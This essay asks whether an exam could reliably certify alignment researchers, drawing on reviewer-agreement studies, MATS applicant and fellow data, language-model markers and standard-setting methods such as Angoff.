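But some of the convergence would disappear in an exam. Cooper and colleagues measured agreement within a group that had spent a working day talking, whereas Baig and colleagues checked each judgement against people outside the conversation. A group can settle on a reading that another group wouldn't share. The raters were also close collaborators, and one of them had supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings in the dataset. The criticisms varied from very weak to excellent, which makes agreement easier. Even with only four people, the meetings took about 35 minutes of markers' time per criticism, on top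 of the first reading.

The project's raters scored separately how central an objection's target was and how successfully the objection hit it. They often couldn't tell a strong attack on a minor point from a weak attack on the main one, so two raters who agreed about an objection could give it opposite scores on both scales. Cooper and colleagues therefore multiplied the two scores together. If a certifier marks "importance" and "rigour" separately, some disagreements between its markers may only be about which heading a fault belongs under.

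### What happened when a conference reviewed papers twice

The disagreement may be specific to alignment and may fade as the field matures. Machine learning is an older, larger field with much clearer measures of success, and its leading conference, NeurIPS, has twice tested whether its reviewers agree.

In 2014 the organisers had two committees independently review about a tenth of the submitted papers. The committees reached different decisions on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large. This time the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 per cent.

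The committees therefore agreed on 77 per cent of papers, the same figure as for the TASTE benchmark. The result is less impressive here because the committees rejected most papers, so random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have agreed about 65 per cent of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.35 in 2021 and 0.31 in 2014. These values are close to the 0.36 for confident alignment researchers after discussion, even though the reviewers had full papers with results and the alignment researchers had only 280 words about work that nobody had done.

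For candidates, the more alarming figure is that each committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Beygelzimer and colleagues found even less agreement about the very best papers. The two committees picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations and had only 3 in common, which was 8 per cent better than chance. An exam that tried to identify the top 3 per cent of candidates might do equally badly.

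The experiment probably overstates the reviewers' inconsistency somewhat. Some authors replied in detail only to the committee that seemed more favourable, so the two committees didn't always have the same information. The organisers later asked the people in charge of the disputed papers what had happened. In 48 per cent of the answers they said the paper was borderline, and in only 7 per cent they said the other committee had been right.

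More careful reading wouldn't have removed all of this disagreement. In a related survey, pairs of co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better, though they had presumably spent months on the work. Agreement on two-thirds of the comparisons is 0.33 after correcting for chance, so even people who know the research thoroughly may not agree much more than the committees did.

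Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, went back to the 2014 scores, which they had collected as that year's organisers. They split each score into a part shared by all of the paper's reviewers, a part for the reviewer's general generosity, and a part for the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27 respectively, so about half of the variation left after correcting for generosity was personal opinion.

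They also compared the papers' scores with their later citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, the two had no detectable relation (a correlation of 0.05). Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but the pattern suggests that reviewers are better at recognising weak work than at ranking good work. That ability would suit an exam of minimum competence better than one meant to find the best researchers.

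### How many markers would be enough

If one marker is unreliable, an exam can use several and average their marks. The Spearman–Brown formula, which earlier showed the effect of adding questions, also works for markers, with *r* as the reliability of one marker. To give the average mark a reliability of *R*, an exam needs *k* = *R*(1 − *r*) / (*r*(1 − *R*)) markers. A common minimum for exams with serious consequences is *R* = 0.8. If one marker's reliability is 0.2, then *k* = (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.2) = 16, so every answer needs 16 markers. If each marker had six minutes per proposal, as the TASTE researchers did, marking one proposal from each of 1,000 candidates would take 1,600 hours in total.

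It's hard to say which value of *r* is realistic. If marks follow a bell curve, the correlation between two markers is sin(π(*p* − ½)), where *p* is how often they agree on which of two answers is better. The 53 per cent agreement in TASTE gives a correlation of about 0.09, which would require 39 markers. With an error of 5 percentage points either way, as few as a dozen markers could be enough, or the markers might have no shared judgement for averaging to reveal.

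The NeurIPS scores suggest that either four or ten markers are needed, depending on how *r* is estimated. If half of the variation is shared, *r* is 0.5 and four markers are enough. But with three reviewers per paper, the formula then predicts that the average scores of two committees should correlate at 0.75, and in 2014 they correlated at 0.55. A correlation of 0.55 implies an *r* of about 0.29, which would require ten markers. One possible explanation is that reviewers on the same committee read and discussed one another's reviews, which made their scores more alike without bringing them closer to another committee's. In TASTE, too, discussion within a pair did not generally bring its members closer to the other pair.

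The formula assumes that markers make independent mistakes. Sixteen markers who all trained in the same research group might agree perfectly and still miss the same merits. An exam board that wants its average mark to reflect the quality of the work has to recruit markers who think differently, even though this will make its agreement statistics look worse.

### Why one good answer is weak evidence

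Even a perfect mark for a proposal measures only that proposal, and the candidate may have had no other good ideas that year.

From the 1970s onwards, researchers who watched doctors work through simulated patients found that doing well on one case was a poor predictor of doing well on another. A doctor who quickly found the cause of one patient's chest pain might miss an ordinary thyroid problem in the next. Examiners call this case specificity. They had hoped to measure a general ability to solve clinical problems, but much of a doctor's performance depended on what they knew about the particular case. Many medical schools therefore replaced a few long examinations with a circuit of short ones, in which students move from room to room and meet a different patient and examiner in each.

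Alignment research probably has the same problem, and it may be worse because the field has less shared knowledge. The experimental researcher who noticed that her lie detector was measuring the length of answers may have remembered a similar mistake from an earlier project. She might miss an equally simple fault in a chart of a model's behaviour during training.

Case specificity changes how a certifier should spend its markers' time. Take the exam in which one marker's reliability is 0.2, so that 20 per cent of the variation in marks reflects differences between proposals and 80 per cent comes from the markers. Suppose that only 8 of the 20 points reflect candidates who are better in general, and the other 12 reflect candidates who suited a particular question. These shares are invented, but they aren't extreme. With *q* questions and *m* different markers for each, the reliability of a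 candidate's average is

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.12/*q* + 0.80/(*qm*)).

| Design | Readings per candidate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 question, 16 markers | 16 | 0.32 |
| 4 questions, 4 markers each | 16 | 0.50 |
| 16 questions, 1 marker each | 16 | 0.58 |

All three designs require the same amount of marking. In the first, the markers can judge the proposal fairly accurately but still know little about the candidate, and even an unlimited number of markers would raise the reliability only to 0.40. The last design is best for the certifier but worst for the candidate, who would spend 12 to 24 hours writing, at 45 to 90 minutes per proposal. Shorter questions would reduce this time but would resemble research less.

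In 2026 MATS gave 394 applicants a two-part test of research taste, and its *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports a rank correlation of 0.64 between the parts. That is much higher than one would expect between unrelated medical cases, and MATS considered shortening the test to one part because the two overlapped so much. But both parts used the same invented scenario about nanobots, so someone who understood it well had an advantage in both. The correlation can't show how applicants would have done with a different scenario. A second part about something else would probably overlap less with the first and so be more useful.

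### Can a machine do the marking?

A language model could read 16 proposals from each of 1,000 candidates overnight for much less than researchers would charge. TASTE's main test covered 19 models and 92 pairs of proposals. The best model, Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the human researcher in 60 per cent of pairs, against an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. Kimi K3 got 59 per cent, and the lowest score was 41 per cent. With so few pairs, a model that guessed could score between about 40 and 60 per cent, so only Fable 5 did better than guessing, and only narrowly. The newest model tested came out in July 2026, and later ones may do better.

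The machines' mistakes would matter in an exam. Some models gave different judgements depending on which proposal came first, and in one case the order shifted the model's probability by an average of 25 percentage points. They also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on pairs written for the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs. A marker like this might give a higher mark to a candidate who repeated the question's wording than to one who noticed that the question was badly posed.

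Showing the models examples of the researchers' earlier ratings helped some of them, and Kimi K3 reached 66 per cent. The models' written explanations suggest that they had learned something rather shallow. In one, the model noted that a particular researcher tended to mark down ideas that relied heavily on artificial data, and predicted the score from that. Knowing a marker's habits is a reasonable basis for predicting their scores, but it is a poor way to judge a proposal. This also shows a limit of the benchmark, since one researcher supplied 38 of its 92 answers, and a model with better judgement than that person would lose points whenever the two differed.

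Models have done better at marking criticisms. On the 52 criticisms that several people had rated, GPT-5 (August 2025) was 0.17 away from the final human average, compared with 0.08 to 0.13 for the people's first ratings. GPT-5 was less accurate than the people, but close enough that a model might work as a second reader, with a person looking at an answer again when the model disagrees with the first mark. The model would still need monitoring. Claude Opus 4, for example, called the mistaken objection about Aunt Dahlia's first premise devastating and gave it 0.9 out of 1.

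### When the answer key is an opinion

One way to make markers agree perfectly is to write the answer in advance and use a formula to score responses against it. MATS did this for one 2026 application question that asked applicants to rank risks from AI. The formula compared each ranking with a reference ordering and gave a score from 0 to 100.

The score is also somewhat correlated with success. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, mentors listed 3.8 per cent of the lowest-scoring fifth of applicants as people they would take, compared with 15.1 per cent of the highest-scoring fifth. MATS concluded that the question was worth keeping because it screened applicants effectively with little effort.

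This may be fair for a fellowship that wants people who share its priorities, but it is weaker evidence of competence. Suppose the reference ordering ranks AI systems that escape human control above terrorists who use AI to make a virus. An applicant who has studied biology for ten years and thinks the virus is the nearer danger would lose points, however good their reasons. The mentors may well prefer applicants who agree with the ordering, since many mentors probably hold similar views. The score would then predict the mentors' choices even if the ordering were wrong.

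Cortes and Lawrence argue that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, some variation between them may be good, because it keeps the same kind of paper from being rejected every time. An applicant with unpopular views about AI risk has some chance with ten mentors who disagree with each other, but none with a formula that has the opposite view built in.

A national certificate would make this worse, because a candidate who failed would have nowhere else to apply. The certifier could instead give candidates an argument for a particular ranking of risks and ask them to find its weakest step, as in Cooper and colleagues' dataset. Candidates could then earn full marks whether or not they agreed with the ranking, although somebody would have to read their answers.

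## Whether test scores predict research performance

Applicants who ranked AI risks the way MATS did appealed to more mentors, but a funder wants to know whether high scorers go on to do better research. Checking this step in Kane's chain requires records of people who took a test and then did the job.

The main evidence comes from MATS (2026), an online analysis of several cohorts of applicants and fellows, dated 10 May 2026. It has no named author, hasn't been peer reviewed, and isn't on MATS's own website. Signed reports on earlier cohorts exist, such as *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, but MATS doesn't appear to have published a signed version of these results. The analysis is also inconsistent in places. One page lists 638 applicants to the empirical track who reached the last stage, and another lists 791. Several written summaries make the results sound better or more clear-cut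 than the tables beneath them show, so it is safer to rely on the tables.

### From 2,200 applications to 126 offers

MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time in summer 2026. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied. They described their background and chose one or more tracks. A language model screened out about a tenth of them.

A language model then marked the remaining 1,991 applications against a rubric. The empirical track used a composite score from 0 to 4, with research skills counting for half, technical skills for 35 per cent and soft skills for 15 per cent. Applicants lost 15 per cent of their research mark if their experience was in a neighbouring field and 40 per cent if it was in a distant one. For example, an applicant from a neighbouring field with 4 for research, 2.9 for technical skills and 3 for soft skills would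 score 0.5 × 3.4 + 0.35 × 2.9 + 0.15 × 3, or about 3.2.

In the last stage, 804 people applied to particular streams, each made up of one or more mentors who rank and choose their own fellows. The streams ranked 189 people, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. In most of the 2026 results below, an applicant counts as successful if at least one stream ranked them.

MATS measures how well a score separates successful applicants from the rest using the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Suppose two successful applicants scored 80 and 60, and three unsuccessful ones scored 70, 50 and 40. The successful applicant has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, all except 60 against 70, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5.

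An AUC differs from the share of correct decisions. A programme that predicted rejection for all 2,203 applicants would have been right about 94 per cent of the time, but its AUC would have been 0.5.

### The coding test

Applicants to MATS cohorts 7, 8 and 9, the three before summer 2026, took the same commercial coding test, made by CodeSignal. During the fellowship, mentors rated their fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment". MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the coding scores with whether applicants were admitted and with the average of these ratings.

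| Cohort | Applicants with a score | Admitted | AUC for admission | Fellows with a rating | Correlation with mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

The page's introduction gives an AUC of about 0.77 for cohort 8, but its table gives 0.70. Either way, stronger coders were clearly more likely to get in, but mentors didn't then rate them any higher than the weaker coders who got in.

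Each cohort is too small to show much about the ratings on its own, so it helps to combine the three. The usual method is to convert each cohort's correlation *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), average the three values with weights of *n* − 3, where *n* is the number of fellows in the cohort, and convert the average back to a correlation. This gives a pooled correlation of −0.09, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.23 to +0.05. The data are therefore hard to reconcile with even a modest positive correlation, such as 0.2, among admitted fellows.

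MATS calls the finding robust and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight when choosing researchers. The recommendation is reasonable, but the numbers have several explanations other than the test being useless.

### Reviewers could see the scores

The coding scores' success at predicting admission is less impressive than it looks, because the people who decided on admissions could see the scores. Any trait that reviewers knew about and favored would have predicted admission, even one unrelated to research ability. MATS also counted cheaters' scores as zero, which would raise the AUC if reviewers rarely admitted cheaters.

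The composite score has the same problem. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 among all 1,683 applicants to the empirical track but only 0.68 among the 791 who reached the last stage. MATS used the composite to decide who got that far, so most applicants with low scores had no chance to impress a mentor. Counting them as successful predictions inflates the 0.82 figure.

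The 2026 cohort took a different coding test. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports an AUC of 0.61 for this test among 676 applicants in the last stage. Adding the test to the composite raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.69, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

One small comparison seems to favour the test. In 2026 MATS advanced 14 applicants who would otherwise have been rejected, because they were among the top coders. Mentors ranked 5 of them, compared with none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced in the normal way. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* concludes that the coding route added clear value. But the 14 coders had an average composite score of 2.55, slightly above the average for everyone in the last stage, while the comparison group averaged 0.06, so mentors may have ranked the coders for other qualities.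 Even if coding skill explains the difference, a ranking reflects a mentor's judgement of an application rather than the applicant's research performance.

### Range restriction

MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, and they mostly did well on the test. When scores vary less, a correlation that was strong among all applicants looks weak among the admitted ones, an effect called range restriction. Similarly, height is a much weaker predictor of who will be the best player in a professional basketball league, where almost everyone is tall, than in a crowd.

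If people got in on their test score alone, there is a standard correction:

*R* = *ru* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1))

Here *r* is the correlation among admitted people, *R* is the estimated correlation among all applicants, and *u* is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of all applicants' scores divided by that of admitted people's scores. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 points for applicants and 10 for admitted fellows, so that *u* is 2, and the correlation among fellows is 0.20. The corrected correlation is 0.40 / √1.12, or 0.38. The test would then explain about 14 per cent of the variation in performance among all applicants, compared with 4 per cent among fellows.

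This correction alone can't make the coding test a good predictor. With the same value of *u*, it would raise the top of the pooled interval only from 0.05 to 0.10. It would leave a correlation of zero unchanged and make a negative one more negative.

### Fellows who got in despite weak coding

The formula fails when admission also depends on other things, as it did at MATS. An applicant with a poor coding score could still get in with excellent research experience, but one without other strengths would usually be rejected. The weak coders among the fellows therefore tend to be strong in other ways. If those strengths make them good researchers, coding scores can seem not to predict research performance, or even to predict it negatively.

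The effect can be large. Suppose coding skill and other strengths are unrelated among applicants, and all the measures follow bell curves. Later performance correlates at 0.3 with coding skill and at 0.5 with the other strengths. Mentors weight both equally and accept the top tenth of applicants. Among those accepted, the correlation between coding skill and performance is −0.05. The correction formula would change that to −0.06, even though the true correlation among applicants is 0.3.

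So MATS's pooled result of −0.09 could come from a useful test. If so, coding scores should be negatively related to the other qualities that got people in. The separate ratings offer a partial check of this. The pooled figures below use the same method as before and assume that mentors rated the same fellows on everything.

| Mentors' rating | Cohort 7 | Cohort 8 | Cohort 9 | Pooled | 95% interval |
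|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain skill | −0.06 | −0.12 | +0.08 | −0.03 | −0.17 to +0.11 |
| Research execution | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.21 to +0.07 |
| AI safety knowledge | −0.18 | −0.33 | +0.05 | −0.15 | −0.29 to −0.01 |
| Mission alignment | −0.29 | −0.33 | −0.14 | −0.25 | −0.38 to −0.11 |

MATS describes these correlations as small and inconsistent, but the one for mission alignment is negative in all three cohorts, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Among those admitted, the better coders seem to have been less committed to the field's aims, or at least their mentors thought so. This would happen if reviewers accepted committed applicants despite weak coding and excellent coders despite weaker commitment.

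It is probably not the whole explanation, though. A good coding test should predict research execution if it predicts anything, but its correlation with execution is about zero. MATS also estimated the effect of coding scores while holding other application features constant. In the invented example, this would recover the test's true value because it compares people with equal strengths elsewhere. In MATS's data, the effect was still small or negative. The samples were tiny, and reviewers may have noticed strengths that the features didn't record, so this evidence against the coding test is suggestive at best.

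### Predicting performance from the whole application

A coding test covers only a small part of research, so adding other information about applicants might improve predictions. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, a statistical model combines coding scores with education, the topics applicants knew and, for cohorts 8 and 9, human reviewers' scores. It explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings. The written summary gives less than 25 per cent "across cohorts", but only the first figure is below 25 per cent.

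The two higher figures overstate how well the model predicts, because MATS fitted and tested it on the same few fellows. A model with enough features can always find patterns in a small group, even if the features are meaningless. With *p* meaningless features and *n* people, it will explain *p*/(*n* − 1) of the variation on average. From its description, the model seems to have used five features for cohort 7 and nine for the others.

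| Cohort | Fellows | Variation explained | Expected from meaningless features | Left after the usual correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 8% | 9% | 0% |
| 8 | 67 | 34% | 14% | 23% |
| 9 | 55 | 26% | 17% | 12% |

In cohort 7, the application features were no better predictors than random numbers. The results for later cohorts are better, possibly because of the reviewers' scores, which MATS didn't have for cohort 7.

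MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* tests those scores on their own. People had scored each application for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. The four scores explained 16 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings in cohort 8 and 18 per cent in cohort 9, or about 12 per cent in both after the same correction. The corrected figure is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.35 and is the most encouraging result in the analysis.

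MATS also had a language model read the same applicants' materials and count the skills each applicant was familiar with, practised in or expert in. The counts explained 5 and 6 per cent, about as much as meaningless features would. MATS used a richer automatic rubric for its 2026 cohort but hasn't applied it to the older applications, so human reviewers haven't yet been shown to outperform the system MATS actually uses.

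### A take-home test from outside MATS

The composite score has had one independent check. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a stream in 2026 and gave some applicants a five-hour research-engineering task that they had designed without reference to MATS's rubric. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of +0.05 between the composite and the task results of the 87 people who completed it. The coding test had a slightly higher correlation, at +0.15.

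With 87 people, neither figure is precise. The interval for the composite runs from −0.17 to +0.26. These applicants had passed several rounds of selection, which narrowed the range of their composite scores. If the standard deviation among all applicants were 1.5 times as large, correcting for this would raise the top of the interval to 0.37. The result is therefore compatible with anything from a composite that has no predictive value to one that predicts fairly well.

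More surprisingly, applicants with high marks for mathematics tended to do worse on the five-hour engineering task. The AUC for scoring above the median was 0.34, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Mathematicians may be worse at such tasks, or the result may come from how applicants were selected, since those with weak mathematics must have had something else to recommend them, and that may well have been engineering. MATS also tested seven measures, which made it more likely that one would give a striking result by chance.

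Although the take-home task avoids the circularity of mentors' choices, it is also a test. Agreement between two tests can show that they measure something similar, but both could still miss what makes someone good at a six-month project.

### The research-taste test

Of all the tests, the research-taste exercise comes closest to measuring what an alignment exam would be meant to measure. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.63 (interval 0.57 to 0.69) for predicting whether a stream ranked an applicant. Mentors ranked 47 per cent of the applicants whose answers exceeded expectations and 12 per cent of those whose answers fell below them.

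The exercise appears to measure something that the composite misses, since the two had a correlation of only 0.03. Using both raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.67, though the interval for the improvement just includes zero. This is promising for an exam, but the outcome being predicted is again admission. Mentors whose streams had asked for the test could presumably see the results, and applicants who took it were stronger to begin with. The 2026 fellowship had only just begun when MATS did its analysis, so the fellows had no ratings yet, and it was still unknown whether the exercise predicts research taste at work.

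MATS was also too confident about its composite. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* says that applicants in the lowest tenths of the last stage "essentially never get ranked", and suggests excluding the bottom 30 to 40 per cent. But in its table, mentors ranked 19 per cent of the lowest tenth and 30 per cent of the third-lowest. Excluding the bottom 40 per cent would have removed about 33 of the 130 people in the table whom mentors ranked. Some of those 33 had probably reached the last stage by special routes, so somebody may already have noticed a strength that their composite didn't reflect.

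### How good are mentors' ratings?

All this assumes that a mentor's rating accurately measures a fellow's research performance. If it doesn't, a test could look like a worse predictor than it is.

The four ratings don't seem to measure four separate things. In MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, one common factor accounts for 60 to 69 per cent of the variation, although the text says up to 80. If the ratings were unrelated, the figure would be about 25 per cent. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor who likes a fellow gives high marks for everything. Or able people may simply be better at everything. Telling these explanations apart would require a second person who had watched the same fellow closely, and few people besides the mentor do.

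Mentors also use only a small part of the scale. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives average ratings between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for four cohorts. The middle half of fellows in cohort 8 had ratings between 6.56 and 7.75, so a mentor who is 1.2 points more generous than another could move the same fellow from the bottom quarter to the top quarter. One mentor, commenting on an earlier MATS report, said they gave 7s and 8s to people they were excited about and felt bad giving a 9 or 10 unless it was obviously deserved.

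Random differences between mentors would weaken every correlation with their ratings. The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the ratings' reliability. A common estimate of the reliability of a single supervisor's ratings in ordinary jobs is about 0.52, which would shrink a true correlation of 0.30 to 0.22. But like range restriction on a single test, these random differences can't turn a positive correlation negative.

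Other measures of the fellows' work don't settle the question. Fellows write a research plan during the programme, and other people score it. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that these scores had correlations with mentors' ratings of +0.23, +0.11 and +0.06 in cohorts 7, 8 and 9, which pool to about 0.13. So mentors and the people who score the plans barely agree on how good a fellow is. The plan scores were no better at predicting who would publish, with correlations between −0.03 and +0.08.

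Publications are easy to count. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 for predicting which fellows would publish. These figures are probably too high, because the samples had only 21 to 87 fellows and MATS tested its models on the same people it used to fit them. Past publications were the most useful feature in the later cohorts. Publication also takes time. Only 14 per cent of the fellows in cohort 9 had a paper after about six months, compared with 94 per cent of a group from cohort 6.

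People also disagree about what mentors should value. In a public exchange, a critic of MATS said that the typical fellow had got worse over the years and that many fellows could no longer explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. The critic suspected that mentors' ratings had not fallen because more mentors now wanted only machine-learning skill. A representative of MATS rejected the claim about fellows' knowledge but largely agreed about the ratings, saying that mentors increasingly cared about carrying out research well. If the critic is right about what the field needs, an exam that perfectly predicted mentors' ratings would help the field choose the wrong people.

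### Doctorates and medical training

Universities have far more data than MATS, but they have run into many of the same problems. In 2001 Nathan Kuncel, Sarah Hezlett and Deniz Ones combined many studies of the GRE, a test used for graduate admissions at American universities. After corrections, its general verbal and quantitative sections correlated at a little over 0.3 with students' grades but only about 0.1 with how much research they produced. Subject tests, such as the one in chemistry, correlated more strongly, at about 0.4 with grades and 0.2 with research output.

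This slightly strengthens the case for an alignment exam, because it suggests that questions about a field predict research performance better than general reasoning questions do. But a correlation of 0.2 leaves 96 per cent of the variation unexplained. Test scores predict grades much better than research performance, perhaps because students earn many of their grades by taking more exams.

In 2019 Casey Miller and colleagues reported that GRE scores did little to predict which American physics students would complete their doctorates. The physicist Michael Weissman replied that the study couldn't support this conclusion, partly because students admitted with low scores would have needed other strengths to get in. Both could be right in a sense, because the scores may help in deciding whom to admit even if they are of little help in comparing students who have already been admitted.

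Programmes that train doctors to do research are perhaps a closer comparison, since they also choose a few people from a strong pool and hope that they will become researchers. In one study of 4,659 alumni across the United States and 593 graduates of two universities, undergraduate grades and scores on the medical school admission test did little to predict how students performed or whether they later worked in research. Everyone in the study had passed a demanding admissions process, so it can't show how applicants with much lower scores would have done.

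American hospitals long ranked applicants for trainee doctor posts by their scores on the first part of the medical licensing exam, which tests for minimum competence. Those scores predict marks in later written exams much better than they predict skill with patients. Since 2022 the examiners have reported only a pass or fail for that part.

A student effective altruism group at Yale scored applicants to an introductory fellowship and later found that the scores didn't predict who stayed involved with the group. The organisers pointed out that a fellow might have been deeply influenced and then left to work on more important projects, and their measure would have counted that person as a failure.

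### Evidence from ordinary jobs

Employers have studied tests for about a century, mostly by comparing scores with supervisors' ratings. An influential 1998 review reported correlations of around 0.5 for several methods. In 2022 Paul Sackett, Charlene Zhang, Christopher Berry and Filip Lievens reexamined the evidence and argued that earlier researchers had corrected too much for range restriction. Many studies had tested current employees whom the company hadn't hired based on the test, so the range of their scores wasn't very restricted, but researchers had corrected the results as though it were.

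| Selection method | Estimate from 1998 | Sackett and colleagues' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |

A structured interview uses the same questions and scoring for every candidate, and a work sample has candidates do a piece of the real job. The revised figures are averages over many kinds of job, so a particular test might do much better or worse. They are also a warning against defending MATS's coding test with a generous value of *u*, because a correction is only as good as the information about how people were selected.

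An alignment exam whose scores had a correlation of 0.4 with research performance would predict it about as well as the better selection methods predict performance in ordinary jobs. If scores and performance follow bell curves, a person in the top half of the exam results would have a 63 per cent chance of being in the top half for performance. That is useful when a fellowship must reject most of its applicants and has little else to go on, but it is weak evidence for giving a particular stranger a year's salary.

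MATS still asked applicants to its winter 2027 cohort, which starts in January 2027, to take a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Applicants to the empirical track could then face assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a coding assessment of three to five hours. The long coding assessment is closer to a work sample than the old test was, so this seems sensible to try. If MATS hid one of the scores from mentors until they had rated their fellows, it would remove the circularity and much of the trade-off between coding and other strengths. MATS would need more than one cohort, since detecting a correlation of 0.2 reliably takes about 190 fellows and a cohort has about 120.

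## Setting the pass mark and counting the errors

A certifier has to pass or fail every candidate, even when scores predict research performance only moderately well. NCME's *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025), a teaching text, defines the passing score as the lowest one at which a candidate counts as competent or receives the credential. Luck can affect the result for candidates near that score. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 marks and a reliability of 0.8, the typical error in one score is 10√(1 − 0.8), or about 4.5 marks. Someone whose true level is two marks above the pass mark would fail about one sitting in three.

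### The Angoff method

Psychometricians have proposed more than 30 ways to choose a pass mark. One of the most widely used is the Angoff method, which the psychologist William Angoff outlined in 1971. A panel of practitioners first agrees on a description of a barely competent candidate. Each panelist then independently estimates the chance that such a candidate would answer each question correctly. The sum of a panelist's estimates is the score they expect the candidate to get, and the average of the panelists' sums is the pass mark.

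Here are three invented judges and five invented questions worth one mark each:

| Question | Judge A (experiments) | Judge B (theory) | Judge C (evaluations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise reward hacking in a described case | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Choose suitable data for testing a trained model | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Notice that a lie detector may be measuring length | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Find the flaw in a definition of accepting shutdown | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
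| Choose the most informative of three experiments | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| **Sum** | **3.10** | **2.70** | **3.70** |

The average is 3.17 out of 5, or 63 per cent. Scores are whole numbers, so a candidate needs four correct answers to pass. If Judge B alone had set the mark, three would have been enough.

Ricker, who reviewed the method, treats the standard deviation of the judges' sums, here 0.50, as the pass mark's standard error. This overstates the error, because the average of several judges' sums varies less than a single judge's sum. Dividing by the square root of the number of judges gives 0.29, or about 6 marks on a 100-question exam if the judges disagree to the same degree. Even an error of that size can greatly change how many candidates pass. If candidates average 60 marks with a standard deviation of 15, 58 per cent of them pass when the pass mark is 57, but only 27 per cent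 when it is 69.

Many certifiers add a second round of estimates. In the British vocational exams that Novakovic studied, judges discuss their first estimates and see statistics on how candidates performed before making final ones. The statistics are useful because a judge who expected 80 per cent of barely competent people to answer a question correctly may learn that only 35 per cent of all candidates did. Discussion is less certain to help, as the TASTE experiment showed.

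### Who is barely competent?

All of this depends on the judges imagining roughly the same person. Assessment Strategies Inc.'s *The Angoff Method of Standard Setting* (2014) bases the method on this "borderline or minimally competent candidate". Babcock's *Standard Setting Produces Fair Results on Initial Certification Exams* describes how the American Board of Radiology asks certified radiologists to start by listing the knowledge and skills of someone who would just barely pass. Radiologists share a long training, and many have supervised a trainee who was only just ready to work alone.

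Alignment researchers probably don't share a picture of the barely competent candidate. One judge may imagine someone who can run a planned experiment and check the result, while another imagines someone who can find a counterexample without help. The judges, who already disagree about what good research is, would also have to agree on what the candidate is barely competent to do. Starting a boot camp, working under a mentor and working alone on a year's grant require very different levels of skill.

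A narrower purpose would help, because mentors who have supervised several fellows could probably describe someone just ready for a supervised fellowship, at least within one track. A certifier could also ask mentors to sort people they know into "ready" and "not ready", give both groups the exam, and put the pass mark where it best separates them. The mentors would then judge people they had worked with instead of an imaginary candidate. But the certifier would need dozens of volunteers in each track, including enough who weren't ready.

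NBCRNA, which certifies nurse anaesthetists in the United States, describes another safeguard in *Standard Setting*. It combines the Angoff method with the Hofstee method, in which judges state the lowest and highest pass marks and failure rates they would accept. The certifier then compares these limits with the actual scores and looks for a compromise. This makes a panel less likely to fail nine candidates in ten by accident. But judges need some idea of how many candidates are competent before they can say what failure rate is acceptable.

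### How many of those who pass are able?

Suppose 1,000 people take an exam and 100 of them could do good alignment research. If the exam classifies 80 per cent of each group correctly, 80 of those 100 pass, along with 180 of the other 900. Only 80 of the 260 people who pass, or 31 per cent, could do good alignment research, and 20 people who could do it fail.

Now suppose the same exam has 500 able candidates out of 1,000. This time 400 able people and 100 others pass, so 80 per cent of those who pass are able. If *b* is the share of candidates who are able and *a* is the share of each group that the exam classifies correctly, the able share of those who pass is

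*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

A funder therefore can't interpret a certificate without knowing something about who took the exam. A pass could be strong evidence if nearly all the candidates came from good research programmes, but much weaker evidence if anyone with an internet connection could try. Opening the exam to strangers was one of the main reasons for having it, but doing so may lower the value of a pass.

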